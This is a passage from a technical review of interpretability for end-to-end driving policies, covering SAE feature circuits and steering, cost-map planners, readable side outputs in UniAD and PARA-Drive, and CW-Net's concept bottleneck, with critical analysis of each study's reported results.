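A named feature may still have no effect on the trajectory. Activation patching tests this by replacing one feature's value with another and rerunning the rest of the network. Motzkus and Bernhard replace it with the feature's average $\bar{z}_i$ over the dataset. The influence of feature $i$ on scoring head $h$ is the average change in the head's output $f_h$,

$$I^{\text{act}}_{h,i} = \mathbb{E}_z\Big[\big|\,f_h(z) - f_h\big(z^{(i \leftarrow \bar{z}_i)}\big)\big|\Big].$$

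This requires a separate run for every feature and scene. Attribution patching is a faster approximation that multiplies the gradient by the size of the replacement,

$$\alpha_{h,i} = \frac{\partial f_h(z)}{\partial z_i}\,(z_i - \bar{z}_i),$$

so one backward pass covers all features for a given head. Motzkus and Bernhard rank the features by this estimate and run the exact test only on the best-ranked ones, twice as many as they intend to keep.

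The shortcut can discard an important feature because the gradient is zero once the output has levelled off, as in the two-cue braking example. If a head computes $\min(1, z_i)$, and $z_i$ is 2 in the current scene and 0.2 on average, the shortcut estimates an effect of zero. The exact test would replace $z_i$ with its average and reduce the output from 1 to 0.2, an effect of 0.8. But the feature is never tested this way unless its gradient is non-zero in other scenes.

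The last step keeps every link whose influence exceeds a set fraction of the strongest influence on the same head. These links form a circuit, a small diagram of which features affect which outputs. Because the threshold is relative, every head keeps at least one feature, even if all influences on it are tiny.

Motzkus and Bernhard computed the circuit of GTRS's "car ahead" features from the ten scenes in which each feature was most active. The features influenced all the scoring heads. When the researchers repeated the analysis for candidates likely to hit the car ahead, the features influenced the two collision-related heads much more strongly, as they should in a scorer that works properly.

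One of these features, number 58, also influenced the predicted traffic-light score. Motzkus and Bernhard explain this as a learned correlation. A car close ahead often means a queue at a junction, so the head uses the car as evidence about the light. If they are right, this shortcut could fail at a red light with no queue.

Alternatively, feature 58 might respond to the traffic light as well as the car. The scenes that activate it most strongly contain a close car, but because of the same correlation, many probably also contain a traffic light, which the label "car ahead" leaves out. Removing only the light from the image would show whether the feature's activation depends on it. GTRS complied with traffic lights in 99.9% of cases in this study, so a small influence could look prominent in the circuit without ever changing the chosen trajectory.

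Motzkus and Bernhard also note that the traffic-light head gives its highest score when the scene contains no traffic light, so a high score reflects missing evidence of a violation, which attribution methods trace less well than evidence that is present. They propose training future heads to predict violations and inverting the result.

### Switching off three features

Motzkus and Bernhard then used the circuits to repair GTRS. Feature 177 had a negative influence on several heads, which they took as a sign of harmful behaviour, and features 59 and 71 were closely correlated with it. They set all three to zero in every scene and retested the policy without retraining it.

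| Measure | SAE, all features on | Three features off |
|---|---|---|
| EPDMS | 0.496 | 0.593 |
| Drivable area compliance | 0.746 | 0.875 |
| Driving direction compliance | 0.894 | 0.965 |
| No at-fault collision | 0.918 | 0.972 |
| Time to collision | 0.900 | 0.967 |
| Traffic light compliance | 0.999 | 0.999 |
| Ego progress | 0.638 | 0.538 |

The repair raised EPDMS by 0.096 compared with the same SAE without the repair, and by 0.069 compared with the policy without an SAE, which scored 0.524. The share of trajectories leaving the drivable area fell from 25% to 12%, but progress also fell by about a sixth. In the examples that Motzkus and Bernhard show, the repaired policy replaces fast, risky trajectories with slower ones that stay in the lane.

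The improvement is large, but it does not show that the researchers found a fault. They do not say what any of the three features responds to, so the repair relied on influence scores without a diagnosis. A negative influence does not by itself indicate a fault. For example, a feature that detects a pedestrian should lower the scores of trajectories that lead towards the pedestrian, and switching it off would be dangerous.

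They also don't say whether they chose the features and measured the gain on separate scenes. If they used the same scenes for both, part of the gain may come from selecting features that happened to suit those scenes. They don't report what happens when three other features are switched off. With 256 features there are about 2.8 million possible sets of three, and some will raise the score by chance. The five top-k SAEs in the comparison above scored from 0.418 to 0.552 with nothing switched off, a wider spread than the gain from the repair. A convincing test would choose the features on one set of drives, then use another set to compare switching them off with switching off random sets of equally active features.

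The starting point was also unusually weak. In published results for single GTRS models on navhard, NAVSIM's difficult test split, only 2–5% of trajectories leave the drivable area in the original recordings and 9–11% in the synthetic follow-up scenes. Motzkus and Bernhard start from 25% and end at 12%. They don't name their test split, so the comparison is rough, but *SV-WAM* (2026) reports that all methods score markedly lower on navhard than on the ordinary split. The repair may therefore have undone damage introduced by the SAE or by their version of the model. Sub-scores for the policy without an SAE would settle this, but the paper reports only its total score.

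Even if the gain is real, the repaired policy may simply be more cautious. An engineer could make a scorer more cautious without an SAE by giving predicted progress less weight when ranking candidates. Motzkus and Bernhard don't report a comparison with this reweighting, which would show whether the features offer more than a different balance between progress and safety.

They describe the result as better closed-loop behaviour, but NAVSIM doesn't run a continuous closed loop. In the original version (*NAVSIM*, 2024), the policy plans once per scene without feedback, and other road users replay their recorded movements. In the second version, Cao and colleagues let other vehicles react to the car by a simple rule, but pedestrians still follow the recording and the policy sees only images prepared in advance. Neither version shows what happens when a car drives more slowly for several minutes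 in real traffic.

### Features of a single-camera planner

Gagvani and colleagues built their own planner, which receives one front-camera image, four seconds of ego status and the route command. The planner forms a single vector, the query, from the ego status and the command, then adds information from the image in four transformer blocks. It generates 50 candidate trajectories from the final query and scores them. The team trained an SAE on this final query, using 415,663 frames from a Waymo dataset of unusual driving scenes.

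They linked features that tend to be active in the same frames and obtained four clusters containing 161 of the 384 features. The clusters corresponded to driving straight slowly, driving straight fast, turning left slowly and turning right slowly. When they assigned each frame to its most active cluster, the cluster matched the route command in 98.3% of frames. A second clustering method put 94.3% of the features in the same groups, so the clusters do not depend much on the method.

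The 98.3% accuracy is weak evidence of how the planner understands the road, because the query contains the route command from the start. Speed, which separates the two straight clusters, is also an input. The figure is also less impressive than it sounds, because always answering "straight" would have been right for between 78% and 89% of the frames. That range is implied by the accuracies for each command, which were 99.8% for straight driving, 92.9% for left turns and 86.4% for right turns.

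To measure how much the features depend on the image, Gagvani and colleagues ran 9,000 images with each of the three route commands and two ego histories, one for a stationary car and one for a car moving at about 6 m/s. The image alone accounted for 14.3% of the variance in the features, and combinations of the image with the other inputs accounted for another 18.5%. The route command alone accounted for 26.1%, the ego history alone for 24.0%, and their combination for 16.9%. About two-thirds of the variance therefore did not depend on the image.

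The proportions would differ in normal driving. The experiment gave turn commands two-thirds of the time, often on roads where no turn was possible, which inflates the effect of the command. A factor that explains little of the variance can also still matter for safety. For example, a red light may change only a few features, but the car has to stop for it.

### Amplifying features

Gagvani and colleagues also steered the planner by amplifying one feature at a time:

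$$z_i' = \max(0,\; z_i + \alpha s_i),$$

where $s_i$ reflects how much the feature normally varies and $\alpha$ goes up to 2. They decoded the changed features into a new query, let the planner generate and score new trajectories, and repeated this in the 64 frames where each feature was most active. Feature 137 had the clearest effect on braking. At full strength it raised braking by 0.7 standard deviations on average, and braking increased in all 64 frames.

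Feature 137 belongs to the cluster for fast straight driving, whose strongest frames show less braking than average. An engineer who relied on the cluster's label would have expected the opposite effect from amplifying it. For 270 features, the team compared each feature's normal correlation with braking to the effect of amplifying it, and the signs agreed for only 56.7% of them. For path curvature, the signs agreed for 40.3%, below the 50% expected by chance.

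A second comparison used edited images. A vision-language model examined 1,000 frames and proposed a usable edit for 615 of them. An image generator made these edits, which included turning 193 green lights red and adding 145 pedestrians and 46 stop signs. For the features that responded most to each kind of edit, the team compared how much the edit changed the feature's activation with how much amplifying the feature changed braking. If a feature detects red lights and causes braking, both changes should be positive.

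The correlation was $r = 0.172$, so one quantity explains about 3% of the variance in the other. The signs matched in 61% of cases, against about 50% by chance. Gagvani and colleagues call the alignment consistently positive but acknowledge that some features respond to the edits without translating cleanly into braking. The examples with individual features are more persuasive than this overall result.

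Faulty edits may explain part of the weak agreement, since the generator sometimes warped the scene or deleted parked cars. The two measurements also come from different frames. A more direct test would be to take an image in which the generator has turned the light red, set one feature back to the value it had when the light was green, and check whether the planner still stops. If it drives on, the feature carried the information about the light to the trajectory.

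### Choosing a better candidate

To test whether the features could help improve the policy, Gagvani and colleagues trained a small adapter network to predict the scorer's error for each candidate and correct the score. The candidates stayed the same. In an open-loop test, the adapter reduced average displacement error by 3.44% and improved the chosen candidate's average rank from 16.7 to 15.6 out of 50.

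They ran two controls. An adapter that received the original activations instead of the SAE features reduced the error by 2.74%, and one with an encoder of the same size, trained from scratch together with the adapter, reduced it by 2.86%. Most of the improvement therefore comes from adding a correction network, not from the SAE. The planner's error was 1.40 metres, so the SAE features improved on the original activations by about one centimetre. They used the error on the validation data to decide when to stop training, then reported results on the same data. They also don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so this difference could be noise.

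### Steering a motion-prediction model

SAE features can also help construct a direction for a quantity chosen in advance. In *Words in Motion*, Taş and Wagner (2024) did this for models that predict the movements of road users but don't drive a car. The models' inputs are past movements, map data and traffic-light states, with no camera images. To build a control vector for speed, Taş and Wagner collected activations for fast and slow road users, took the differences, and extracted their main direction $v$. Adding $\tau v$ to the activations makes the model predict a higher or lower speed, depending on $\tau$. In a second version, they computed the differences between SAE features and decoded the result back into activations.

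The predicted change in speed was nearly proportional to $\tau$ both with the SAE (correlation 0.993) and without it (0.988). With the SAE, $\tau = -50$ reduced the predicted speed by about 50%, which makes $\tau$ easy to use.

Taş and Wagner then altered the test recordings so that everyone moved at half speed. The best of the model's six predictions had an error of 3.27 metres without correction and 1.17 metres with $\tau = -50$. This shows that the vector can compensate for a change in speed, but the team knew the size of the change when they set $\tau$, so the model did not have to detect it.

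The "slow to fast" and "pedestrian to vehicle" vectors were only 10.9 degrees apart, and 7.8 degrees apart with the SAE. The angle is small because vehicles in the data are usually faster than pedestrians. Raising a pedestrian's predicted speed therefore pushes the activations almost exactly towards those of a vehicle.

### Unnamed features and memorised scenes

Motzkus and Bernhard consider it generally infeasible to name every feature in a dictionary. In Gagvani and colleagues' planner, 223 of the 384 features belong to no cluster, and a cluster label such as "slow left turn" describes the scenes in which the cluster's features are active, not each feature's role. A few well-understood features may be enough to locate a fault during debugging, but unnamed features are a more serious problem for validation because they can still raise the score of a dangerous trajectory.

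Some features may be memorised rather than general. *Beyond Task Success* (2026) studies this distinction in robot policies, where memorised features are tied to particular episodes, objects or short pieces of movement. It tells the two apart partly by how many episodes a feature occurs in. The risk of memorisation is high in driving data, where many frames come from the same drive or place. Motzkus and Bernhard suspect that larger dictionaries memorise more and that archetypal SAEs do badly for this reason.

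Their ego-status score includes a penalty for memorisation:

$$S = 0.5\,F_{\text{cmd}} + 0.5\,R^2_{\text{ego}} - 0.2\,\max(0,\; a_{\text{sc}} - a_{\text{random}}).$$

$F_{\text{cmd}}$ and $R^2_{\text{ego}}$ measure how well probes read the route command and the car's motion. $a_{\text{sc}}$ is the accuracy of a probe that identifies the recorded scenario, and $a_{\text{random}}$ is its accuracy by chance. The penalty for identifying the scenario is mild. With perfect scores on the first two terms, the chosen SAE could still score 0.910 if the probe identified the scenario 45 percentage points more often than chance.

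Another simple check is to count how many separate drives the scenes that most strongly activate a feature come from. If all the strongest scenes for a feature labeled "yellow markings at left turns" come from one junction, the feature may represent that junction and may stay inactive at other junctions with yellow markings.

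## Policies that also output a readable scene

Designers can train a policy to output a readable description of the scene, rather than trying to name its features after training. Besides a trajectory, such a policy outputs boxes around other vehicles, a map of the lanes, the predicted movements of other road users, or an occupancy map, which is a top-down grid with the probability that something will be in each cell. Engineers can check these outputs against labels, but the outputs don't always affect the trajectory. Gagvani and colleagues' single-camera planner has no outputs of this kind.

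### A cost for every place and time

Zeng, Luo and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-end Interpretable Neural Motion Planner*, built a planner around a cost map, a grid that gives each place at each future moment a number for how bad it would be to have the car there. The planner, first published in 2019, takes lidar data and a detailed road map, and works as follows:

1. Stack the last ten lidar scans and the road map into a top-down grid of 20-centimetre cells, reaching 70 metres ahead and behind and 40 metres to each side.
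2. Run a convolutional network over the grid to get one set of shared features.
3. In one branch, compute a box around each vehicle and its position at every half-second of the next three seconds.
4. In another branch, compute seven cost maps, one for the present and one for each of those half-seconds.
5. Sample trajectories that the car could physically drive. Each combines a straight line, an arc or a steadily tightening curve with a constant acceleration between −5 and 5 m/s².
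6. Add up the costs along each trajectory and choose the cheapest.

If $c^t$ is the cost map for time $t$ and $s^t$ the position at that time, the planner chooses

$$s^* = \arg\min_{s} \sum_t c^t(s^t).$$

Suppose the car ahead is braking. Keeping the current speed gives penalties of 2, 6 and 40 for the car's positions at three successive moments, a total of 48, while slowing down gives 3, 4 and 5, a total of 12. The planner slows down, and an engineer can see that it rejected the alternative mainly because of the penalty at the third position.

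Nobody can label the correct cost of a patch of road, so Zeng and colleagues train the map by comparing the human driver's trajectory with sampled ones. For each recorded scene, the loss is

$$L = \max_i \sum_t \big[\,\hat{c}^{\,t} - c_i^t + d_i^t + \gamma_i^t\,\big]_+ ,$$

where $\hat{c}^{\,t}$ is the cost at the human driver's position, $c_i^t$ the cost at the position in sampled trajectory $i$, and $d_i^t$ the distance between the two. The penalty $\gamma_i^t$ applies if the sampled trajectory breaks a rule, for instance by hitting a vehicle, and the brackets replace negative values with zero. If the human's position costs 10 and a sampled position 3 metres away costs 12, the loss at that moment is 1, and training widens the gap until it reaches 3. A rule violation with a penalty of 20 would require a gap of 23.

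Training therefore determines only the differences between costs, so a value of 12 means nothing by itself. A patch of high cost also has no label, and may represent a vehicle, a kerb or a habit of the recorded drivers.

In an open-loop test on drives from several North American cities, 0.78% of the trajectories chosen using the learned costs would have hit another vehicle within three seconds. The rate was 1.72% for a network that imitated the human drivers directly, and 2.21% when Zeng and colleagues replaced the learned costs with hand-written ones that were low on the road ahead and high inside every detected box. The imitating network stayed closer to the human's path, with an error after three seconds of 1.92 metres, compared with 2.35 metres using the learned costs.

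*Lift, Splat, Shoot* (2020) learns a similar cost map from cameras alone and uses it to rate a fixed set of template trajectories.

### On the path to the plan, or beside it

A policy can connect its readable scene to its plan in two basic ways:

```
Plan computed from the scene:

  sensors --> features --> readable scene --> plan

Scene as a side branch:

  sensors --> features --> plan
                  |
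                  +------> readable scene
```

In the upper arrangement, sensor data can affect the plan only through the readable scene. In the lower one, the policy uses the same features to compute the scene and the plan separately, so the scene can be correct without affecting the plan.

The Neural Motion Planner outputs a cost map and vehicle boxes, and the boxes are easier to read. The planner chooses a trajectory by summing costs from the map, so changing those costs can change the plan. The boxes don't enter the sum. If the network draws a box around a stopped car but gives the road there a low cost, the planner may drive into the car.

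The policy in *Perceive, Predict, and Plan* (Sadat, Casas and colleagues, 2020) predicts semantic occupancy, a map of which cells are occupied and by what kind of thing, and uses this map directly as a planning cost. An engineer can therefore see what a high cost stands for. *PARA-Drive* (Weng, Ivanovic and colleagues, 2024) describes another policy, ST-P3, as also using its predicted occupancy for planning.

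PlanT, a planner from 2022, receives a list of objects and the route instead of sensor data, so a person can read all of its inputs. Such a planner can still learn shortcuts. In *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?*, Holtz, Hanselmann and colleagues (2026) cite a warning from work on PlanT's successor, PlanT 2.0, that a planner can overfit to spurious correlations if the training routes are always in the same places and other road users always behave alike.

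A side branch is much like a probe trained together with the policy, except that its training also changes the policy by adjusting the shared features. As with a successful probe, a correct box does not show whether the planner uses the information.

Features that work well for the side branch may even work badly for the planner. Holtz and colleagues' policy turns six camera images into a grid of 100 × 100 cells around the car, which one part of the network uses to detect objects and another uses to plan. Finer grids had improved detection in earlier work, but here the planner drove better with a coarser one. Cropping a fifth of the grid from each side of the planner's input and merging the remaining cells in 4 × 4 blocks raised its success rate on Bench2Drive from 36% to 57%, while the open-loop trajectory error only fell from 1.45 to 1.43 metres. With 5 × 5 blocks, the success rate was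 41%.

Holtz and colleagues suspect causal confusion. Without the compression, the planner's attention peaked sharply in distant cells that contained nothing relevant, and in one scene the planner attended strongly to a traffic light but ran the red light. Better evidence is that hiding the outer cells from a planner trained with them raised its driving score from 66.9 to 71.8 without retraining, so information from those cells had been making the driving worse. A display of detected objects would probably not have revealed this, because the detector uses only the parts of the grid around each object, while the planner can use all of it.

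### Correcting a plan with the readable scene

Some policies combine the two arrangements. They plan from internal features and then use a readable output to correct or reject the result. The best-known is UniAD, which Hu, Yang and colleagues (2023) presented in *Planning-oriented Autonomous Driving*. It converts six camera images into bird's-eye-view features, and five parts then work on these:

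- The tracking part forms a vector for each road user and one for the policy's own car.
- The mapping part forms vectors for lanes, lane dividers and crossings.
- The motion part lets these vectors exchange information and predicts several possible paths for each road user.
- The occupancy part predicts which cells each road user will occupy.
- The planner combines the vector for its own car with the route command, gathers further information from the bird's-eye-view features, and outputs a trajectory.

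UniAD also converts the tracking vectors into boxes that people can read, but the planner receives information from the vectors, not the boxes. Hu and colleagues report a case in which the planned trajectory remained reasonable even though the tracking part missed some objects. This is an advantage for safety but a problem for explanation, because the plan did not depend on the list of detected objects.

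The occupancy map, however, does affect the final plan. If $\hat{\tau}$ is the planned trajectory and $\hat{O}^t$ the predicted occupancy at time $t$, UniAD looks for a corrected trajectory $\tau$ that minimises

$$f(\tau) = \lambda_{\text{coord}}\,\lVert \tau - \hat{\tau} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_{\text{obs}} \sum_t D(\tau_t, \hat{O}^t).$$

The first term keeps the trajectory near the original plan. $D$ grows as a position gets closer to occupied cells, so the second term pushes the trajectory away from them. UniAD makes this correction only when driving, not during training. In Hu and colleagues' test, the correction reduced the collision rate, averaged over one, two and three seconds, from 0.73% to 0.53%, but increased the displacement error from 1.07 to 1.15 metres.

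InterFuser, the policy in *Safety-Enhanced Autonomous Driving Using Interpretable Sensor Fusion Transformer* (2022), passes its readable outputs to a safety controller that keeps the car's actions within a safe set. For example, suppose a policy sets a target speed of 12 m/s and its outputs show a stopped vehicle 15 metres ahead. Braking at 4 m/s² would take 18 metres, so a controller that requires the car to be able to stop in time would cap the speed at about 11 m/s. Because the cap depends entirely on the readable scene, the controller won't slow the car for a vehicle the policy fails to detect, and it will slow the car unnecessarily for one that isn't there.

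*AlignDrive* (2026) uses predicted movements in a similar way. It generates many combinations of path and speed, and penalises those that would cause a collision if other road users moved as predicted. It also has purely auxiliary outputs, including a prediction of ego status, which it computes only during training.

A controller's correction explains why the final plan differs from the original, but not why the policy produced the original. If InterFuser's controller slows the car for a stopped vehicle, the reason the policy planned a higher speed is still unknown. Engineers need a record of both plans because frequent corrections may hide a serious fault in the policy.

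### Locating a fault

Suppose a policy that plans from its readable scene hits a car pulling out of a side street. The engineer replays the seconds before the crash and checks the outputs in order:

| Finding | Fault |
|---|---|
| There is no box around the other car | Not detected |
| There is a box, but the predicted path stays in the side street | Wrongly predicted |
| Box and prediction are correct, but the trajectory into the car costs less than a safe one | Wrongly weighed |
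| Box and prediction are correct, but every candidate trajectory hits the car | No safe candidate |

Each fault needs a different fix. More labelled examples of partly hidden cars may help with the first fault, but they won't help a planner whose options never include braking hard enough.

The engineer can confirm the diagnosis by correcting the output and rerunning the planner. If adding the missing box produces a plan that avoids the car, the missed detection was enough to cause the crash. If the box comes from a side branch, adding it never changes the plan, because the planner doesn't receive it. The engineer would have to change the shared features instead, as Jeon and colleagues did with probe directions. In the Neural Motion Planner, the engineer has to start from the cost map, because a location can have a high cost even when its box is missing.

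UniAD is harder to debug because information reaches its planner by several routes. The survey *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026) warns that even when such a unified model performs well, it may be unclear which part is responsible.

The labels also limit what these outputs can show. The Neural Motion Planner's boxes cover only vehicles, so a missing box around a pedestrian is not a detection error. Holtz and colleagues found that Bench2Drive's training data labels parked vehicles in only two CARLA towns. A detector trained on this data learns to include parked cars in some places and leave them out in others. Holtz and colleagues add that the planner may learn a shortcut from such labels, because telling parked cars from moving ones becomes part of the training task.

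### What UniAD and PARA-Drive found about the extra tasks

Researchers test whether readable outputs help planning by removing some of them and retraining the policy. When Zeng and colleagues did this, a planner trained without the detection task or the rule penalty had a collision rate of 1.42% after three seconds. Adding the detection task lowered the rate to 1.40%, and adding the penalty as well lowered it to 0.78%. The detection task alone therefore barely reduced collisions, though it slightly reduced crossings of solid yellow lines, from 3.85% to 3.26%. Labels of other vehicles still helped, because the penalty relies on them to identify collisions during training.

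UniAD's results, from open-loop tests on nuScenes, seemed to make a stronger case:

| Training tasks | Displacement error | Collision rate |
|---|---|---|
| Planning only | 1.13 m | 0.77% |
| Planning, tracking, mapping, motion | 1.01 m | 0.72% |
| All of these and occupancy | 1.00 m | 0.43% |
| All five tasks, with a separate output branch for each | 1.15 m | 0.94% |

Hu and colleagues conclude that planning needs both motion and occupancy prediction, and that the parts have to be connected. Adding all the tasks as separate branches gave worse results than planning alone.

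Weng and colleagues then found faults in how UniAD's test counted collisions. The test ignored the direction the car was facing, divided the road into half-metre cells, and left out pedestrians. Under these rules, trajectories that human drivers had driven safely counted as collisions in 0.38% of cases. The test discarded those frames before scoring a policy, but the same errors could still make it count a policy's near miss as a collision. UniAD's improvement from 0.72% to 0.43% is smaller than this error rate, so it is weak evidence.

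Using a corrected test, Weng and colleagues removed connections from UniAD one at a time. Removing both the link from mapping to motion prediction and the final occupancy correction lowered the collision rate from 0.40% to 0.13% and the displacement error from 0.83 to 0.53 metres. They found that the correction often produced zigzag trajectories near several objects, probably because it was not used in training. This contradicts Hu and colleagues, who had measured a benefit from the correction.

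They also measured what happens when the planner has to work from a readable output. They took the bird's-eye-view features away from the planner and gave it the output of one part, either in readable form or as internal vectors:

| Source | Collisions with readable output | Collisions with vectors | Error with readable output | Error with vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Motion prediction | 0.97% | 0.14% | 1.10 m | 0.54 m |
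| Mapping | 1.22% | 0.20% | 1.59 m | 0.58 m |
| Occupancy | 1.85% | 0.38% | 3.26 m | 0.78 m |

The readable form performed much worse in every case. This is the clearest evidence of why designers turn readable outputs into side branches. The comparison is somewhat unfair, though, because a planner that receives only boxes has no lanes to follow, and Weng and colleagues don't report results for a planner that received boxes, map and occupancy together in readable form.

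The good result for the mapping vectors is odd, because a map of lanes contains no other vehicles. The vectors may contain more than their name suggests, or the test may require little knowledge of other traffic. In the same test, a network that received only the car's own motion also had a collision rate of 0.20%. Its rate rose to 0.94% on the frames with turns and lane changes, so these frames are more informative than the whole dataset, which is mostly straight driving.

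PARA-Drive, the policy that Weng and colleagues built from these results, makes every readable output a side branch. Its planner receives bird's-eye-view features, the route command and, optionally, the car's own motion. They retrained a version of this arrangement without each of the other tasks:

| Tasks besides planning | Displacement error | Collision rate | Off the road | In a different lane from the human |
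|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mapping, motion, occupancy | 0.57 m | 0.20% | 0.32% | 1.20% |
| Motion, occupancy | 0.53 m | 0.16% | 0.71% | 3.03% |
| Mapping, motion | 0.82 m | 0.64% | 4.19% | 4.43% |
| Mapping, occupancy | 0.86 m | 0.60% | 4.05% | 4.49% |

Leaving out the mapping task slightly improved the two usual measures but more than doubled the share of trajectories in a different lane. Leaving out the motion or occupancy task made every measure worse. But when the planner also received the motion vectors, it did well without the occupancy task, with a collision rate of 0.14%. The motion and occupancy tasks seem to shape the shared features in much the same way.

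The mapping, motion and occupancy tasks affect PARA-Drive's planning only through training. Engineers can switch off these parts when the car drives without changing the trajectory, which together with other savings makes PARA-Drive 2.77 times as fast as UniAD. The outputs of these parts therefore do not cause the plan.

It is unclear why separate branches helped here but harmed UniAD, because the two studies differ in both training and scoring. The PARA-Drive experiments were also all open-loop, which *DriveTransformer* (2025) criticizes.

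### Results from 2025 and 2026

In more recent policies, the benefit of also training on scene outputs ranges from large to none. In *PRIX* (2025), a camera-based planner trained only on planning scored a PDMS of 70.4 on NAVSIM, and the score rose with each added task, including object detection and labelling the parts of the scene. The paper infers that the planner depends on the features these tasks produce.

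*Do Better Visual Representations Always Lead to Better End-to-End Autonomous Driving?* (2026) found a much smaller effect for *TransFuser*, which had an EPDMS of 83.6 with the extra perception tasks and 82.6 without them. The study then trained the policy's features to match those of one of five large vision models. With the perception tasks, all five gave almost the same results, between 88.8 and 89.3. Without the tasks, the choice of vision model mattered more. The tasks mainly made up for the less suitable vision models, which suggests that a policy needs these tasks less when it can learn good features in another way.

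Holtz and colleagues kept object detection but dropped UniAD's other perception and prediction tasks because these showed no closed-loop benefit in initial tests. Their policy, BevAD, reached a PDMS of 86.6 on NAVSIM, ahead of UniAD (83.4) and PARA-Drive (84.0), which both also train on mapping and occupancy.

The gap is much wider in closed loop. On Bench2Drive, UniAD succeeds on 16% of routes and BevAD on 55%, or 73% with more training data. But this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the tasks, because UniAD learned from a different expert driver and from the recordings with the faulty labels, and BevAD also has a different kind of planner. Other policies on the same benchmark provide similar but inconclusive evidence. SimLingo, which trains on language labels but no object or map labels, has a driving score of 85.1, compared with 84.2 for TF++, which trains on objects, maps, depth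 and labelled image regions.

Holtz and colleagues give no figures for the initial tests that led them to drop the mapping, motion and occupancy tasks. To measure directly how these tasks affect driving, they would need to train BevAD with and without them on the same recordings and compare the versions on the same closed-loop routes.

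## Decisions that must pass through named concepts

A concept bottleneck is a layer that makes a policy's decision depend on a short list of named scores, such as how likely it is that the car is close to a cyclist. Like the Neural Motion Planner's cost map, these scores are a readable intermediate output used to produce the plan, but they reduce the whole scene to a handful of numbers.

The computation has two stages. If $x$ is the input, or the activations of some layer, then

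$$c = g(x), \qquad y = f(c),$$

where $c$ contains one score for each concept and $y$ is the decision. The second stage, $f$, receives nothing except the scores. Designers usually train both stages with a joint loss,

$$L = L_{\text{decision}} + \lambda L_{\text{concept}} .$$

The first term is small when the decision matches the expert's, and the second is small when the scores match the labels that people or programs gave each scene. Without the second term, the scores would be ordinary activations with no names.

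Suppose the second stage is the earlier braking rule, $b = \min(1, r + s)$, and the first stage outputs scores of $r = 0.9$ for a red light and $s = 0.1$ for a stopped car, so the car brakes fully. An engineer who suspects that the red light is a false alarm can set $r$ to zero and see that braking falls to 0.1, without editing an image.

*Driving Through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2024) adds a concept layer to a network that predicts control commands from driving video. The researchers report accuracy competitive with ordinary visual features. They also use the concept scores to judge whether a driver changed the steering or the gap to the car ahead because of something on the road or out of preference. Predicting what a driver did is an open-loop task, so the result doesn't show how such a network would drive.

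The Concept-Wrapper Network (CW-Net) has had the most thorough test of any concept layer in a real car. MIT researchers built it with Motional, a self-driving car company. *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars* (Kenny, Dharmavaram et al., 2024) describes the method and its first tests. On 2 September 2026, *Nature* published a later version with further studies, according to The Rundown's *MIT’s CW-Net helps people spot flawed reasoning in autonomous cars*.

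### Where CW-Net sits in the planner

CW-Net wraps a learned planner, not an end-to-end policy. A separate perception module detects the objects around the car, and the planner receives these objects instead of sensor data. From there it works like a trajectory scorer:

1. Generate 146 candidate trajectories, 143 with hand-written rules and 3 with a motion-prediction network.
2. Encode the scene $s$ as a vector $h = H(s)$.
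3. Combine this vector with each candidate $\tau_i$ to get $z_i = E(h, \tau_i)$.
4. Compute a reward $r_i = R(z_i)$ for how human-like the candidate is, and drive the one with the highest reward.

The planner learned its reward from 80 hours of human driving. CW-Net removes the last layer, $R$, and puts a concept classifier $C$ and a new reward layer $R'$ in its place:

$$c_i = C(z_i), \qquad r'_i = R'(c_i), \qquad \hat{\tau} = \tau_{\hat{i}} \;\text{ with }\; \hat{i} = \arg\max_i r'_i .$$

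One version has eight concepts: turning left, turning right, going straight, slow, stopped, approaching a stopped vehicle, at an intersection, and within three metres of another vehicle. Another has ten, including pedestrians, cyclists, traffic lights and stop signs. Every candidate gets its own set of scores, but the dashboard in the test car displayed only the chosen candidate's scores, as percentages.

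During training, Kenny and colleagues froze the rest of the planner and minimised

$$L_{\text{total}} = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(L_{\text{concept}} + L_{\text{trajectory}}\big), \qquad L_{\text{trajectory}} = -\log \frac{\exp r'_b}{\sum_i \exp r'_i},$$

where $b$ is the candidate that the original planner chose. CW-Net therefore learns to copy the planner's decisions, including the bad ones. The concept loss is a cross-entropy between scores and labels, with extra weight on examples the network gets wrong, because some concepts are rare.

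The team trained the eight-concept version on 500,000 recorded moments and the ten-concept version on 3 million. They paired each moment with 141 additional trajectories, for totals of 70.5 million and 423 million training examples. MIT AeroAstro's *System helps humans predict when self-driving cars will make mistakes*, an announcement of the *Nature* paper, reports a training set of 130 million scenes, each with several labelled concepts. If that figure also counts moment-trajectory pairs, it covers fewer than one million different moments.

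### Driving as before, recognising less well

Kenny and colleagues tested whether the layer made the driving worse by running both planners in closed-loop simulation on nuPlan, a benchmark built from recorded drives.

| Situation | Scenes | Progress, original | Progress, CW-Net | No at-fault collision, original | No at-fault collision, CW-Net |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Following a lane | 968 | 93.9% | 94.0% | 90.9% | 90.9% |
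| Slowing from high speed | 1,099 | 99.0% | 99.0% | 94.3% | 94.5% |
| Starting from a standstill | 919 | 73.6% | 74.1% | 80.3% | 80.7% |

Progress is measured relative to the human driver's. The team reports that CW-Net and the planner it was trained to copy differ by less than 1% on every measure, although two error measures for starts differ by slightly more, in CW-Net's favour. *Inside the Brain of a Self-Driving Car* (Tomov, 2026), a post by one of the Motional researchers, describes this as a comparison with top driving algorithms, but the 2024 figures compare CW-Net only with that planner, which caused a collision in about a fifth of its starts. A better planner may depend on finer distinctions that are harder to express in eight or ten scores.

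The concept scores were much less accurate. On held-out data, mean precision was 23% and mean recall was 77%, so the classifier found most true cases but produced many false positives.

| Concept | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.73 | 0.93 | 0.82 |
| At an intersection (eight-concept version) | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.49 |
| In a pickup and drop-off zone | 0.30 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Approaching a stopped vehicle | 0.20 | 0.89 | 0.33 |
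| Close to a traffic light | 0.16 | 0.62 | 0.25 |
| Close to another vehicle | 0.10 | 0.81 | 0.17 |
| Close to a pedestrian | 0.03 | 0.84 | 0.07 |
| Close to a cyclist | 0.00 | 0.42 | 0.00 |

When the classifier reported a nearby pedestrian, it was right 3% of the time. Kenny and colleagues also report a mean accuracy of 54%, but this number is best ignored. For every concept with both a precision and a recall, the printed accuracy is the average of the two, to within rounding, rather than the share of all classifications that were correct.

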